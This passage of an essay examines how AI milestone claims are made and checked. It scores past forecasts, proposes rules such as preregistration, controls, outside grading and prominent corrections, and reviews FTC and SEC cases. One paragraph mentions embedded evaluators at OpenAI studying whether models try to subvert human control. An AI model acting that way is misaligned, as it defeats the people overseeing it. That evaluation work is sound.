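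| Victor Taelin: HOC has AI that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does | Enthusiast | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus: no single system does more than four of the ten bet tasks | Sceptic | Probably right |
| Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu: no more than one of a list of AI milestones happens | Sceptic | Probably wrong |

The last two outcomes are less certain. Nobody officially counted Marcus's tasks, but the public case for more than four is still weak a year later. In early 2025, the market gave Barnett and Besiroglu only an 8% chance of winning.

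The enthusiasts did badly on dates, but some were not far off. OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes result came less than nine months after McLau's deadline, though from a different model. Someone who expected that proof to take decades would have been much further off, but might never have given a date that could be scored. Sceptics also have an advantage when deadlines are short. If a milestone has a 20% chance of happening in a given year, a person who always says "not this year" will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about AI.

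Predictions about AI are more informative when they give probabilities for both easy and hard tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* makes ten predictions for the year, in areas from video games to mathematics, and gives five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, about four of the first five and one of the second five should come true. Too many failures in the first group would suggest overconfidence about AI, and too many successes in the second would suggest too much caution. Even so, a mathematical prediction that had seemed clearly fulfilled turned out to be ambiguous, and the forecaster delegated much of the scoring to the AI models Fable and Sol.

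## What rules for making claims would help?

A company can announce that it has reached a milestone and only then argue about what counts as reaching it. Six rules would make this harder. People have tried all six, often outside AI, and the evidence that they work ranges from a randomised experiment to almost nothing.

| Rule | A failure it targets | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
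| Publish the criterion before the test | "AGI has arrived", with no test named | A poor criterion is hard to change | Fairly good, from medical trials |
| Run a control that replaces the supposed cause | A virtual fly whose gait came from ready-made controllers | Extra runs | Single cases in which a control changed the conclusion |
| Let outsiders grade | Meta's specially tuned entry on LMArena | Money, time and access | A strong experiment on pollution audits |
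| Report the harness, attempts and cost | Astra's 99.9% set beside Sol's 7.8% | A few sentences and some secrecy | Weak, from medical checklists |
| Wait before endorsing | Ten "unsolved" Erdős problems that others had solved | Delay | Only plausible |
| Correct as prominently as you claimed | Unannounced changes to Astra's published scores | Embarrassment | Partial, from advertising |

### Publishing the criterion first

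The first rule is preregistration, which requires claimants and testers to publish the test, the threshold, the human baseline and the planned analysis before anyone has a result. It applies to both promoters and critics.

The best evidence comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit from the treatment, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers began to register such trials in a public database around 2000, which made it harder to measure many outcomes and then report only the one that came out well. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop.

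AI has some good examples too. ARC Prize published ARC-AGI-3 and its study of human players more than four months before Astra's results. The Finnish researchers who ran a Turing test that year registered their prediction and reported that it was wrong.

The drawback of publishing a criterion is that it may be a bad one. ARC Prize had to replace its first human baseline because one lucky player could set it, and the Clay Institute's wording let a solver use an outside force that most specialists considered irrelevant. A workable rule would allow changes if the tester dates them and reports results under both versions. It would also cover tests that a company never publishes, so that if a company registers ten tests and announces one result, outsiders can ask about the other nine.

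### Replacing the supposed cause

Claims often credit a result to a specific cause, such as a new design or a copied brain. The second rule requires the claimant to run a control for that cause. Eon Systems has yet to publish a control with a shuffled connectome.

In 2025, a control of this kind changed the explanation for a small model's success on ARC-AGI-1. Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, had credited the model's success to its brain-inspired, two-level design. The ARC Prize Foundation replaced that design with an ordinary neural network of similar size, and the score was within about five points of the original. Much of the success came from a loop in which the model repeatedly refined its answer, a feature the company had discussed much less.

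Controls can be expensive, but they need not repeat the full test. Astra's six runs with OpenAI's memory features cost about $118,000 in total, and the six with the standard harness cost about $240,000. Running the standard harness on 10 of the 55 games at the high effort setting would have cost roughly $7,400, and those 10 games would have been enough to reveal a gap as large as Astra's. Nobody seems to have measured whether requiring controls makes a field's claims more accurate, so the case for the rule rests on examples like Sapient's.

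### Letting outsiders grade

ARC Prize launched its ARC Prize Verified programme in November 2025, after organisations had begun quoting their own ARC scores at product launches and even when raising money. Those scores came from different puzzle sets and prompts, so readers could not compare them. Only scores on ARC Prize's hidden tests now count as verified.

The ARC Prize testing policy also guards against pressure from the companies. The foundation discloses its donors, and staff with a stake in a laboratory take no part in decisions about it. It publishes a model's results within 30 days of the model's release, so a company can't hide a bad score. If someone manipulates a result, the foundation can remove it and ban them.

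Verification has gaps. The academic panel that oversees the programme reviews the methods but not each result, and five AI laboratories helped pay for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation also has to send its hidden games through the companies' own systems and rely on agreements that they will not keep the data. Finally, verification covers only the score, not what people claim it means. The foundation itself produced Astra's 99.9%, but that did not help settle whether the "AGI era" had begun.

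Outsiders can test a model through a public interface with little cooperation from the developer, but they need much more to check claims about unreleased models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that would work inside the company. They will mostly examine safety claims, not capability milestones, but the terms of their work show what an outsider may have to accept in return for access.

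Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused.

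*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and an OpenAI oversight committee will get the unredacted report.

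Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The critics are right that this falls short of the promise, but that doesn't settle whether the assessments are good, and the reports are not out yet.

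Who chooses and pays the assessor can matter a great deal. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, as was normal there. Others were randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and researchers rechecked some of the readings. The second group of auditors falsely reported far fewer factories as clean, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. OpenAI's programme is closer to the usual arrangement in Gujarat because the company picks the assessors, although at least Transluce refuses its money.

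Assessors can also say how much a company removed from their report, so that readers know which reports to trust more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks. METR's November report on Anthropic had to disclose that the company had withheld something important to its conclusions.

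### Reporting the harness, attempts and cost

Under the fourth rule, a claimant describes the harness and reports the number of attempts, what they cost and how the claimant chose among them. Following this rule takes a few sentences and would have prevented the misleading comparison between Astra and Sol. Researchers have written long checklists for this purpose, and two are especially useful for milestone claims.

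For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed these down with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a new test for language models.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability being tested | 78.2% |
| Some argument or evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
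| A comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Where a paper did define the ability, the definition was a contested one in 47.8% of cases. The researchers make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability.
2. Test that ability and nothing else.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused material.
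5. Check whether models have already seen the questions.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors.
8. Justify the claim that the test measures the ability.

The third is easy to overlook. The AIME, an American mathematics contest that developers often use as a test, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that scores well on it may not do as well on problems with awkward numbers.

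The figures are approximate. One expert reviewed most of the papers, and when two reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, such as the one behind Astra's hallucination rate. The study found faults in existing tests but did not try out its own checklist, so it can't show that the checklist leads to better tests.

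The other checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), is a standard for how developers report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the test was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, the baseline for comparison, and how the results were interpreted. Under the standard, developers should report the number of runs, results under alternative conditions, and details of the people in any human baseline. They should also say what result would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. Because the criteria apply only to the report, a developer could meet all of them with a bad test.

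Later that year, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By their count, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one report, and the other seven were met in none. None of the companies stated in its report what would prove its conclusions wrong. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, but they invited the companies to object to the grades.

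Reed and colleagues' examples show that poor reporting can hide an ability as well as exaggerate one. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which looked like no progress. That version asked the model to pick a single correct answer. When the test's makers used their harder version, which requires all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI could not have followed that method, which was published after its report, but it could have warned that the easier version might be saturated. Google's report gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini was ahead of human experts on three of six tests and possibly level on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one.

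These three reports came out before the standard, so they can't show whether it changes anything. There is some reason for hope from medicine, where a 2012 review by Lucy Turner and colleagues found that journals that endorsed CONSORT, a checklist for clinical trials, tended to publish more complete reports, though the difference was clear on only a few items. A checklist that companies are free to ignore will probably do less. According to tairc's *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like*, the average developer's score on one transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index's questions and the companies it covered.

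### Waiting before endorsing

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out the strictest waiting period. Normally a refereed journal has to publish the solution first, and mathematicians then have at least two years to examine it. The institute may appoint a committee of at least three people, including two experts on the problem, only after it decides that mathematicians have generally accepted the solution. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not award the prize before September 2028.

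A computer has already checked that proof, so the main remaining reason to wait is to decide who deserves credit. Under its rules, the institute must consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it may include the people who published them in the award. That could help Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had published their method, but it would do less to settle an argument about private drafts.

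This process can be slow. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded the prize, the only Millennium Prize so far, in 2010. Such a long wait may suit mathematics, where a theorem stays true, but it would be useless for most AI milestones because a model is out of date within months. The wait also applies only to the prize, so OpenAI was free to announce its result at any time.

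A pause of a few days before an announcement would give outside experts enough time to check many AI claims, including the one about the ten Erdős problems. OpenAI later took such a pause so that outside mathematicians could check its unit-distance result. No study shows that these pauses reduce overclaims. Warnings should be exempt, because a company that finds a dangerous ability ought to tell the people at risk before it has perfect evidence.

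### Correcting as prominently as the claim

The last rule requires a claimant to publish a correction where the claim appeared, make it as noticeable as the claim, and leave the old figure visible with a date. OpenAI did not do this when it revised published metrics after Astra's launch, five of them by TNW's count.

American regulators have sometimes forced companies to correct false claims. For decades the maker of Listerine mouthwash advertised it as a protection against colds. In 1975 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the company to spend about $10 million on advertisements that included a statement that Listerine would not prevent colds or sore throats. Surveys afterwards found that fewer people held the false belief, but many still did. Prominent corrections therefore help, but they don't fully undo the original claim. Requiring them may also make companies reluctant to admit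 mistakes, which is a reason to judge a company less harshly when it corrects a mistake promptly than when others have to force it to.

### What the law already requires

American law has a version of the first rule for advertisers. FTC policy requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before publishing it. According to the FTC guide for businesses, that means objective evidence, and at least as much of it as the company claims to have in the advertisement. A claim published without this evidence can break the law even if it later turns out to be true.

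The FTC has applied this to an AI milestone claim. DoNotPay, a subscription service, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and had not hired any lawyers to check it. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reported that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order, announced in February 2025, required it to pay $193,000.

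The order also required something close to a prominent correction. According to the FTC's summary, DoNotPay had to write to everyone who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 and warn them about the limits of its legal features. Before it compares itself to a professional again, it needs what the order calls "competent and reliable evidence", meaning objective tests by qualified people using methods the profession accepts. A member of the public also asked for compulsory disclaimers about errors, but the FTC declined, saying that its ban on unsupported claims already dealt with the main problem.

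Securities law protects investors in a similar way. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had said its drive-through system removed the need for human order takers, although people were helping with most orders. As in the criminal case against the founder of the shopping app Nate, investigators could compare the claim with what the software had done.

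Most claims about general intelligence would escape these laws. The FTC acts on claims that matter to someone's decision to buy or use a product, so it would have little reason to act on claims about Eon's fly, which was not for sale. Whether it would act on a research announcement by a company that sells the model is less clear, because customers may well choose a model for its test scores. Vague claims are even better protected, because American courts generally treat broad boasts as "puffery", on which no reasonable person would rely. "AGI has arrived", for example, contains no fact that a court could check. The law may therefore push companies towards vaguer claims. Fines of a few hundred thousand dollars also mean little to the largest developers, though a company that breaks an FTC order risks much heavier penalties.

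### A one-paragraph template

A short standard paragraph would cover most of what these rules ask a claimant to disclose:

> On [date], [system and settings] scored [result] on [test]. The human baseline is [score, people and conditions]. The system used [harness and tools]; with [control], it scored [result]. The figure is the [best, average or only result] from [number] runs, which cost [amount]. [Judge], which has [ties to the developer], ran the test. [Publisher] released the criterion on [date]. The result does not establish [the nearest stronger claim].

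For Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, it would read:

> On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort, scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. That run used OpenAI's memory features. With the standard harness, Astra scored 54.8% at the same setting and 62.7% at its best. The 99.9% run was the best of six, one at each effort level, and cost $18,817. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by members of the public who completed it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that accepts donations from AI laboratories, ran the test, which it had released on 25 March 2026. It released the current baseline by 14 April. The result does not establish AGI or skill at open-ended work.

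Filling in the template forces the writer to keep separate runs apart. OpenAI's launch post gave the 99.9% alongside the 96% of levels on which Astra beat the human baseline, but ARC Prize took the 96% from a different run. The Japanese version of the post also wrongly credits OpenAI with setting the human baseline, probably because a translator misread "our" in a quotation from the foundation's president. A line naming the judge would have made that mistake easier to catch.

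The template will not fix headlines by itself, since the effort to make health press releases more careful improved headlines only slightly.

### Objections

Some of these rules would slow science down, but mostly they would delay the announcement and not the work. ARC Prize tested Astra before its release and published both scores on launch day. Under preregistration, researchers can still publish an unexpected finding and say that the test was unplanned. The Clay Institute's two-year wait would be far too long for a product launch, which is a good reason not to copy it.

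Rules that require outside grading would partly favour rich laboratories. ARC Prize tests commercial models only if the company earns more than $10 million a month from them. Smaller teams can apply if they publish their code, but a run may cost up to $10,000, and the foundation's fund reimburses at most $2,500. Disclosure costs much less, since a small team already knows how many attempts it made. Stronger claims could also require more evidence. A team reporting a score on public puzzles might only have to share its logs, while one claiming human-level ability would need an independent test.

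**Assessors come to depend on companies for access.** One who embarrasses a company may not be invited back. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, TNW, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include a request for time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw, but for a disputed milestone it would let the claim circulate uncorrected. If the results from Gujarat carry over to AI, it would help most to pay assessors from a common fund and not let the company choose them. Until then, assessors can at least publish their terms, as Transluce did.

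**Rules for making claims are hard to enforce on social media.** The law can reach some posts, since Global Predictions had made its false claims on social media as well as on its website, but it can't do much about an executive's opinion that AGI is here. Even a short post has room for the essential details, such as "Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features and 62.7% with the standard harness." Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems would have been accurate, and hardly any longer, if it had said that GPT-5 found *published* solutions to ten problems *listed as open*.
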